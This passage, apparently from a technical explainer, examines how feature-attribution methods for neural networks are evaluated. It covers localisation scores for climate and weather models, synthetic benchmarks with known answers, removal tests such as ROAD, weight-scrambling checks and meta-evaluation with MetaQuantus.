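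They trained a fully connected network, which receives each map as a list of numbers, and a small convolutional network, which keeps the grid. Both networks assign each map to a decade, and the researchers computed a year from the decade probabilities. The fully connected network chose the right decade for 67% of the test maps and the convolutional network for 71%. Their typical errors were 5.1 and 4.5 years, respectively.

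The attribution methods fall into two groups. The gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each cell. NoiseGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, and FusionGrad alters the input as well. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and several variants of LRP estimate how much each cell contributed to the output. LRP-z follows both positive and negative contributions, while LRP-αβ, with the usual settings, follows only positive ones. LRP-composite uses different rules in different layers, so the researchers applied it only to the convolutional network.

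They chose a region of the North Atlantic (10–80°W, 20–60°N) as the mask. They then scored 50 randomly chosen maps per method and converted the results to skill scores.

On the fully connected network, every method had low skill by both rank accuracy and Top-K intersection. For the comparison between the two networks, Bommer and colleagues used only Top-K, and no method scored above 0.33 on either network. The order of the methods changed a lot:

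| | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | 9 | 10 |
| Highest localisation skill | LRP-αβ | FusionGrad |
| Place of LRP-αβ | first | second to last |

LRP-composite came last on the convolutional network. Bommer and colleagues attribute the difference in ranking between the two networks to what each learned, since the convolutional network's relevance lies in groups of cells and the other network's can change from one cell to the next. That is plausible, but the standard errors cover only variation between maps, not between training runs, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking would hold if the networks were retrained.

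LRP-αβ's first place is also weak evidence that its maps were good. On the same network, its skill on the faithfulness tests was at most 0.42, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z reached up to 0.6. It also did worst of the nine methods on the tests of whether a map changes when the class or the network's weights change.

Bommer and colleagues think the low skill may mean that they chose a region of the wrong size or in the wrong place. They advise researchers to decide first which properties an explanation needs for their task, and say that localisation may matter less if nobody can fix a region beforehand. (These figures come from the preprint. Bommer and colleagues published the journal version in 2024.)

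### How low is 0.33?

The choice of cut-off may account for some of the low Top-K scores. The box is 28 cells wide and 21 cells high, which makes 588 cells. According to the paper's list of settings, Top-K counted the most relevant 10% of all cells, or 1,368. Even a map that ranked the whole box first could therefore score only 588/1,368, or 0.43. The chance level is 588/13,680, or 0.043, so the highest possible skill is

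(0.43 − 0.043) / (1 − 0.043) = 0.40.

The best method's skill of 0.33 corresponds to a raw score of 0.36. If the code used the cut-off in the list, this means that about 490 of the 588 cells in the box, more than four fifths, were among the most relevant 10% on the map.

This can't be the whole explanation, because rank accuracy has no such ceiling and was also low on the fully connected network. But a reader who assumes Top-K can reach 1 will greatly underestimate the best methods.

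The treatment of signs could also affect the scores. For the map of 2068, LRP-z and DeepSHAP gave some areas opposite signs. If the ranking kept the signs, a North Atlantic cell would rank near the bottom for the method that gave it strong negative relevance and near the top for the other. LRP-αβ would have an advantage because it gives no negative relevance when it explains a positive output. The listed settings don't include whether the scores used absolute values.

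### Where the box came from

Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic because of earlier work on the same task. In *Detecting Climate Signals Using Explainable AI With Single‐Forcing Large Ensembles*, Labe and Barnes (2021) trained a small fully connected network on runs of the same climate model. Using LRP, they found that the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia were key regions for the network's predictions.

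The test is therefore partly circular. LRP picked the region on one network, and that region was then used to score attribution methods on a very similar network. If LRP had been wrong about the first network, a method that repeated its mistake would outscore one that avoided it. Labe and Barnes used LRP's alpha-beta rule (LRP-αβ), the variant that later scored highest on the fully connected network. Circularity could explain that result, but LRP-αβ could also have scored highest because it was right.

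A good reply to this objection is that LRP was not the only reason to think the North Atlantic cooling patch might matter. Climate scientists recognise the patch as a feature of climate change, and it appears in the simulated temperature trends themselves, so no neural network was needed to find it. Labe and Barnes also found a cooling trend there in observations from 1960 to 1999.

The reply shows that the data contain a signal in the North Atlantic, but not that the network uses it. Labe and Barnes calculated the ratio of the long-term trend to natural variability in each place and found that it was highest in the tropics and much lower in the subpolar Atlantic. A network that only has to predict the decade might therefore do well without the cooling patch, even if the patch is physically interesting.

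Labe and Barnes also trained networks on simulations in which greenhouse gases or industrial aerosols stayed at their 1920 levels. With greenhouse gases rising and aerosols fixed, relevance was highest in the North Atlantic, and it was weaker in Southeast Asia, where aerosols have a strong effect. The relevance therefore changed with the physics, which is some evidence in its favour, because a method that always highlighted the same places would not have shown this pattern. But the evidence still comes from LRP maps, so it doesn't fully remove the circularity.

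### What the earlier result would predict

A faithful map could score low in the North Atlantic box even if Labe and Barnes were right about their network. Suppose the network relies equally on the three regions they named, each region has 588 cells, and a map ranks all of these cells first, in random order. About one third of the top 588 cells would fall in the North Atlantic, so rank accuracy would be about 0.33 and skill about 0.30, although the map agrees completely with the finding that motivated the test.

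The size of the box causes a similar problem. For their own measurements of the North Atlantic cooling patch, Labe and Barnes used a region from 20 to 45°W and 50 to 60°N. On the later grid, this region would contain about 53 cells, or 9% of the larger box, which also includes New York, Boston and much of eastern Canada. If a network used only the smaller region, a faithful map with ties broken at random would have a rank accuracy of about 0.13 when scored against the larger box, and a skill of 0.09.

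Labe and Barnes also averaged their maps over many predictions and hid relevance that was no higher than networks trained on shuffled data could produce. Averaging can bring out a region that matters a little in most years, even if it ranks first on few individual maps. Bommer and colleagues scored each map separately, and a single year's weather can push other regions to the top of one map.

Gradient times input also puts cooling patches at a disadvantage, as do Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP when their baseline is a map of zeros. These methods give no relevance to a value of zero, as in the skipped heartbeat example, and Bommer and colleagues warn about this for standardised maps, where zero is a cell's long-term average. Late in the century, most cells are far above their long-term average, but a place that has barely warmed may be close to it. The network may use that lack of warming,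 yet these methods could give it little relevance.

Bommer and colleagues concluded from an LRP-z map for 2068 that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic and its cooling patch, even though the localisation scores were low. The two results are compatible if the relevance is strong in one part of the box and weak in the rest. But the conclusion is then based on the map and on LRP-z's good results in the faithfulness tests, not on the localisation score.

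### A cell near the pole is smaller

The cells of a latitude and longitude grid don't cover equal areas, because the lines of longitude meet at the poles. At 60°N, a cell is only half as wide as at the equator. The share of the Earth's surface between two longitudes and two latitudes is

(difference in longitude / 360) × (sine of the northern latitude − sine of the southern latitude) / 2.

The North Atlantic box covers 70/360 × (0.866 − 0.342)/2, or 5.1%, of the Earth's surface but contains only 4.3% of the grid cells, so the chance level depends on whether one counts cells or square kilometres.

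The difference is small here because the box lies mostly in the middle latitudes. It would be much larger for an Arctic mask. The region north of 60°N covers 6.7% of the Earth but contains a sixth of the cells, so a random ranking of cells would score 0.17 there.

Cell size can affect the ranking too. Suppose a map gives every square kilometre of the Earth's surface the same relevance. Each cell's relevance is then proportional to its area, and the largest cells, at the equator, rank first. The top 588 cells all lie within about 4° of the equator, so the score in the North Atlantic box is 0. The same map would have a mass accuracy of 0.051, which is the box's share of the surface.

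A researcher could divide each cell's relevance by its area, rank the cells by the result, and select cells from the top until their combined area matched the mask's. The score would then be the fraction of the selected area that lies inside the mask. Weighting by area is better for claims about the planet, but counting cells is defensible for questions about the network's inputs, since the network receives one number per cell whatever the cell's area.

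### Synthetic climates with a known answer

A researcher can avoid choosing a region by using synthetic climate data. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) generated a million maps of sea surface temperature on a coarse grid with 458 ocean cells. They drew the maps from a normal distribution whose correlations between cells came from real monthly observations, so neighbouring cells and distant oceans vary together much as they do in nature.

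They then invented a quantity for the network to predict, such as the climate of some region. It is the sum of one function per cell:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + ... + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each cell's function consists of straight segments with different slopes, and its value is zero when the cell is at its average temperature. One cell might contribute 2 for every degree above average but −0.5 for every degree below it. Because the cells' contributions are added together, each cell's true contribution is known exactly on every map, relative to a baseline of average temperatures.

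A network with six hidden layers explained 99% of the variation in the function's output on new maps. Mamalakis and colleagues then scored each attribution map by its correlation with the true contributions over all cells, so they needed no mask.

Averaged over 100,000 test maps, the correlation was about 0.8 for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-z and occlusion of one cell at a time. It was almost zero for the gradient and SmoothGrad. As in the two-pixel model, the gradient measures a cell's slope rather than its contribution, and here the two can even have opposite signs. If two cells both have a slope of 1 but their temperatures are +1 and −1, their contributions are 1 and −1.

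More worryingly, LRP-αβ gave positive relevance to important cells throughout the test set, whether they raised or lowered the output. On one map, the Atlantic lowered the true output, but the method gave the whole ocean positive relevance. If the North Atlantic test kept the signs, this may be another reason LRP-αβ came first there, since positive relevance on cells that counted against the predicted decade could have raised its score.

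The four best methods' correlation of 0.8 probably falls short of 1 partly because the true contributions belong to the invented function, which the network only approximates. Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression, which explained 65% of the variation in the output. For a linear model, gradient times input multiplies each weight by the cell's value, which gives exactly what each cell contributes relative to the average map. Yet its average correlation with the truth was only about 0.55, because the regression itself was an inexact model of the function.

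Correlated cells make such errors hard to detect, because a network can shift weight from one cell to its neighbour with hardly any effect on its predictions.

Rank accuracy could be computed on this benchmark by marking the K cells with the largest true contributions on each map, but there is no obvious choice of K because nearly every cell contributes something. The correlation doesn't require choosing K, and it also accounts for signs. The benchmark's main limitation is that in its invented function, no cell's effect depends on any other cell. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that some real physical problems are more complex.

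The same three researchers later built a benchmark for convolutional networks, described in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022). Its synthetic images contain shapes that the network has to recognise, so part of the information is in the arrangement of the pixels. The network classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly. The researchers argue that comparing a network's attribution maps with the known answer is fair only if the network is this accurate.

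### More than one true map

High accuracy may not be enough. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that describe simplified convection and behave chaotically. A network received the system's three variables and predicted their values a short time later. Its predictions explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data.

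Higgs and colleagues used the equations to calculate what the explanations should be. They found that the network's sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best. For the gradient, the mismatch must come from what the network learned, because the gradient is by definition the slope of the network's function. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't guarantee that a map derived from the physics correctly explains the network.

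They also calculated separate references for the slope at a point, the slope multiplied by the input, and the contribution relative to a chosen baseline, because these measure different things. *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, a paper on climate applications, makes the related point that attribution has no single solution and depends greatly on the baseline.

Suppose that on a map from the 2060s, an Arctic cell is 4 degrees above its long-term average and a North Atlantic cell is 1 degree below. A linear model gives a weight of 1 to each degree of Arctic warming and each degree of Atlantic cooling. In the 2050s, the Arctic cell was already 3.8 degrees above average and the Atlantic cell was at its average.

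| Baseline | Arctic contribution | Atlantic contribution | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term average | 4.0 | 1.0 | Arctic |
| The 2050s | 0.2 | 1.0 | Atlantic |

Two attribution maps for the same climate map can highlight different regions and both be correct. One highlights the Arctic, where the climate map differs from an average year, and the other highlights the Atlantic, where it differs from the decade before. If the ground-truth mask covers the Atlantic, the second attribution map scores high and the first scores low. The researcher therefore has to choose which comparison the attribution should explain before drawing the mask.

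### Storms and rain

Weather data contain more compact targets than climate data. A meteorologist can outline a storm, a front or a rain cell on one day's map, and the outline has a physical meaning. Even so, recent work on neural networks for weather has relied on other tests.

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applies LRP to Aurora, a large neural network for weather forecasting, using the storm that struck north-western Europe in October 1987. Relevance for temperature, wind and pressure concentrated at the head of the cyclone and along its fronts. In the baseline, it stayed near fixed features such as the mountains of Scandinavia. To check the maps, the researchers masked the top 1% of pixels in the storm's sector and measured how much the forecast changed.

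The researchers started the backward pass from the network's internal activity inside a chosen target region and set the relevance outside it to zero. If that activity depends mostly on nearby inputs, much of the relevance will end up near the region automatically. A high localisation score for a mask around the same storm would then partly reflect where the backward pass started.

*GeoXplain* (2026) describes software that lets users select a point or a box and explains Aurora's forecast at that point or its average over that box. The box specifies which output to explain, but the inputs that matter may lie outside it because weather moves. Air travelling at 20 metres per second covers 432 kilometres in six hours, so a correct map for a small target could have its highest relevance well upwind. Using the box as the ground-truth mask would count that relevance as a miss.

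Aurora takes the state of the atmosphere at two successive times, and GeoXplain shows relevance only for the later one. GeoXplain's developers say this gave more interpretable maps in preliminary tests. It may be a sensible choice for users, but a localisation score computed from those maps would leave out any information the network used from the earlier time.

For short-range rain forecasts, *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) compares attribution methods by deleting the parts of a radar image that each ranks most relevant and measuring the loss in performance. Integrated Gradients did best. An outline of a rain cell, though easy to draw, would mark only where the rain was, and whether the rain grows or fades over the next hour may also depend on its surroundings.

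## What can be tested when there is no trustworthy mask?

Researchers tested a rain forecast by deleting parts of a radar image, so they didn't have to decide in advance which rain mattered. Other tests that don't need a mask include scrambling the network's weights and comparing the attribution maps of two nearly identical inputs.

### Removing the top-ranked features

A removal test replaces features one after another with a neutral value, starting with the most relevant, and runs the model after each step. On images, researchers call this pixel flipping or deletion. The score is usually the average output over all steps, which should be low if the map is good.

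Suppose a model multiplies features A, B, C, D and E by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 and adds the results. In one row every feature has the value 1, so the output is 10. Over the dataset, A averages 1 and the others average 0. One map ranks the features in the order A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them in the order B, C, D, E, A.

| Features removed | A first, replaced with zero | A last, replaced with zero | A first, replaced with the average | A last, replaced with the average |
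|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average output | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

With zeros, the map that ranks A first gets the best possible result, and the other does no better than a random order. With averages, the map that ranks A last wins, because A already has its average value and replacing it changes nothing. Both maps are correct, but one ranks contributions relative to zero and the other relative to an average row, and each scores better when the test uses the same reference point. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of attribution methods by removal tests is highly sensitive to the replacement value.

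Like rank accuracy, a removal test uses only the order of the relevances. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, show that adding a constant to every pixel's relevance leaves the result unchanged. They propose a penalty for maps whose relevances are out of proportion to their effect on the output. They illustrate it on a photograph of a warplane with an insertion test, which starts from a blurred picture and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so higher scores are better. Without the penalty, a variant of Integrated Gradients scores 0.992 and guided backpropagation 0.975, but with it the scores are 0.809 and 0.908. Walker and colleagues count the reversal as a correction because the guided backpropagation map has less noise. But they judged the noise by eye, and guided backpropagation is one of the methods that failed the scrambled-weights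 test.

### Inputs unlike the training data

When pixels are replaced, the output may fall because the model has lost information it needs, or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of three common replacements. The dataset's average colour barely changes pixels that are already close to it. Random values destroy more information but add unnatural fine-grained noise. Blurring adds less noise but can leave some information in place. Gevaert and colleagues stopped their deletion tests after replacing 15% of the pixels to keep the pictures reasonably normal, so most of the ranking was not tested.

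Hooker and colleagues retrained the network on the damaged pictures, so that it was no longer tested on a kind of picture missing from its training. But the retrained network may use features that the original did not. Gevaert and colleagues therefore regard this as a test of which features are informative in the data, not of which ones the original model used.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can learn the class from the hole and lose no accuracy, which makes the good map look useless.

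Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills the removed region with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the region's shape harder to detect. They report that the ranking of attribution methods depends much less on whether the test removes the most or the least relevant pixels first. ROAD also requires no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

A masked value in a table has no surrounding pixels to blend into it, as it would in an image. Setting the "third class" column of a Titanic passenger to zero leaves a passenger with no ticket class, and setting it to the column's average leaves one who is partly in third class. A researcher can avoid this by copying all of a variable's columns from another row, but the result may still be impossible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Choosing values that fit the remaining columns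 prevents this, but it restores information that the test was supposed to remove.

Gevaert and colleagues noticed another problem when they tried their tests on four tabular datasets. Some tests count how many features must be removed before the predicted class changes. With only two classes, a row whose features have all been replaced by averages has roughly an even chance of getting the original prediction. If it does, the prediction may never change during the test, and every map then gets the same result.

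In a slowly changing time series, the neighbours of a removed step reveal its value almost exactly, so the output may hardly change even if the network relies on that part of the wave. Replacing the step with zero creates a sudden jump, which a network trained on heart recordings might classify as an abnormal beat. Removing longer intervals makes the missing values harder to reconstruct, but the researcher has to choose the length.

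### Checking the size of the relevances

A correlation test removes random sets of features instead of following the ranking. For each set, the researcher adds up the relevances of the removed features and records the change in the output. A high correlation between the sums and the output changes means the relevances have roughly the right proportions. Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation are tests of this type.

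In the five-feature model, when zeros replace the removed features, relevances of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give a correlation of 1. Changing the 4 to 100 leaves the removal result at 2.0 but lowers the correlation to 0.72. Adding 10 to every relevance changes neither result if every set has the same number of features, because all the sums rise by the same amount.

The correlation also depends on the replacement value, and it is noisy on large images, where the researcher can try only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. Gevaert and colleagues got a clearer signal by removing whole segments of each image.

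### Scrambling the weights

Gevaert and colleagues tested whether maps depend on the network by repeating Adebayo and colleagues' scrambled-weights test on eight image datasets. They counted a method as failing if its maps before and after scrambling had an absolute rank correlation above 0.2. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did badly on all eight, as they had in the earlier test. XRAI, which assigns relevance to whole regions of a picture, passed on handwritten digits but failed on other datasets, so a pass on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will pass on another.

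Also, a pass shows only that the map changed, not that the original map was right. A method that used the weights to generate random noise would pass.

The threshold needs adjusting for tables, because two random rankings of ten columns have an average absolute correlation of about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.2, a method could fail even if scrambling the weights had made its map random. This may be why Gevaert and colleagues found higher correlations on the table with the fewest columns.

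### Small changes to the input

A stability test adds a little noise to the input and measures how much the map changes. One version, Max-Sensitivity, takes the largest change over many noisy copies. Stability tests are useful when a person has to act on a single map, since two nearly identical scans with the same prediction shouldn't usually have very different explanations.

A stable map isn't necessarily faithful. A map that gives every pixel the same relevance is perfectly stable, and a faithful map can be unstable. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two features, which have values of 1.00 and 0.99. The gradient correctly gives all the relevance to the larger one. If the smaller one rises to 1.01, the gradient correctly gives all the relevance to that one instead.

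### Do these tests agree with localisation scores?

Gevaert and colleagues included one localisation score, Impact Coverage, in their tests. It adds a patch designed to change the network's answer to a photograph, then measures the intersection over union between the patch and an equal number of top-ranked pixels. For any one picture, this score orders the maps exactly as rank accuracy would.

Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, tended to do best on Impact Coverage, while methods with fine-grained maps, such as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, tended to do better on Deletion. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that only a few pixels of the patch may matter to the network's prediction. Like the map of the hen's head, a map that highlights just those pixels would do well in a removal test but badly in a localisation test.

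Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found better agreement. They placed geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that contained no information about the class, and trained four networks to about 99% accuracy. They then compared the maps of ten attribution methods with the shapes' masks. Among the existing tests, ROAD's results followed the similarity to the masks most closely, and Average Drop did worst. Average Drop multiplies the picture by the map and measures the loss of confidence, so a map of all ones leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect result.

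Their own score, ARCC, did better than ROAD on these pictures, but the two were about equal on a second synthetic dataset. ARCC combines ROAD with rewards for small maps and for consistency. The reward for small maps probably helped on the first dataset, where many of the shapes are very small. They ran ROAD by removing pixels in steps of 20%, so it could hardly distinguish a map that ranks a small shape first from one that ranks it anywhere in the top fifth.

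These results suggest that the two kinds of test agree best when the mask closely matches what the network needs. In Baer and colleagues' time series, where parts of the planted window were often unnecessary, localisation scores hardly predicted the removal results.

The tests without masks also give conflicting rankings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one test was often ranked lowest by another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds that deletion, insertion, ROAD and the retraining test usually rank methods differently. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), however, tests that measure similar properties mostly ranked the methods alike on logical tasks.

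The dataset and the model can matter as much as the test. Gevaert and colleagues found that, by most tests, DeepSHAP did better than the much faster DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every test.

Gevaert and colleagues also report low correlations between most of their tests, but high ones between versions of the same test, such as 0.85 between deletion with average colours and deletion with random values. This need not contradict the finding that the replacement value changes the ranking of attribution methods, because they appear to have calculated each correlation across images, one method at a time, and then averaged. A high correlation then means that both versions give good results on the same images, but they could still rank the methods differently.

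A good result in these tests also does not mean a map will help anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a correlation test were all poor predictors of how useful the maps were in practice.

### Testing the tests

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, which checks evaluation scores with the kind of noise test that Klotz and colleagues used on satellite pictures. A good score should stay nearly the same when the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, and should get worse when the noise is strong enough to change it.

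The table shows some ImageNet results, averaged over the two kinds of noise. The combined score also includes how much the distribution of scores changed. The last row comes from a deliberately useless test that always returned the same scores.

| | Combined score | Same place in the ranking after weak noise | Worse score after strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
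| Scrambled weights | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Sparseness | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Pointing game | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Unchanging scores | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The combined score needs a baseline as much as rank accuracy does. The useless test scores 0.50, higher than faithfulness correlation and not much lower than the pointing game. Faithfulness correlation also looks close to random in the other two columns. With the three attribution methods compared in this experiment, a random ranking would put each method in its old place a third of the time, and a random score would get worse about half the time.

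Hedström and colleagues think the localisation scores responded weakly to strong noise because the masks were large. The response was stronger on a dataset where the mask covered a quarter of the picture. In a smaller comparison of four localisation scores on three networks, rank accuracy and Top-K intersection did best by a narrow margin. Klotz and colleagues found the opposite on satellite pictures, probably because the masks were often very large.

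Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Sparseness, for example, gets a higher combined score than either localisation score in the table, but it measures only how concentrated the relevance is, not whether it is in the right place.

### Choosing a test by the question

A localisation score with planted ground truth is the best way to test whether an attribution method can find a known cause. The researcher should first check that the trained model depends on the planted features. The result applies only to models and data like those in the test.

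A removal test is a more direct way to find out what a particular model used. The test should include a random ranking for comparison and at least two replacement values, because a method that scores best with only one of them may be using that value as its own reference point. Gevaert and colleagues recommend scrambling the model's weights first and discarding the methods that fail that check.

To test whether a model agrees with experts, a researcher needs a region of interest drawn by those experts. Löffler and colleagues recommend first testing whether the maps reflect the model, for example with a removal test. The chance level also matters because it can be high. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, a random point landed inside the object's box 61% of the time.

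Agreement with experts can also be misleading if the researcher trains the network to produce it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a brain-scan dataset where the tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. Training can move more of the heatmap onto the tumour while the network still uses the evidence outside it. To check, the researcher could replace the tumour and the rest of the scan separately and compare how much each change affects the prediction.
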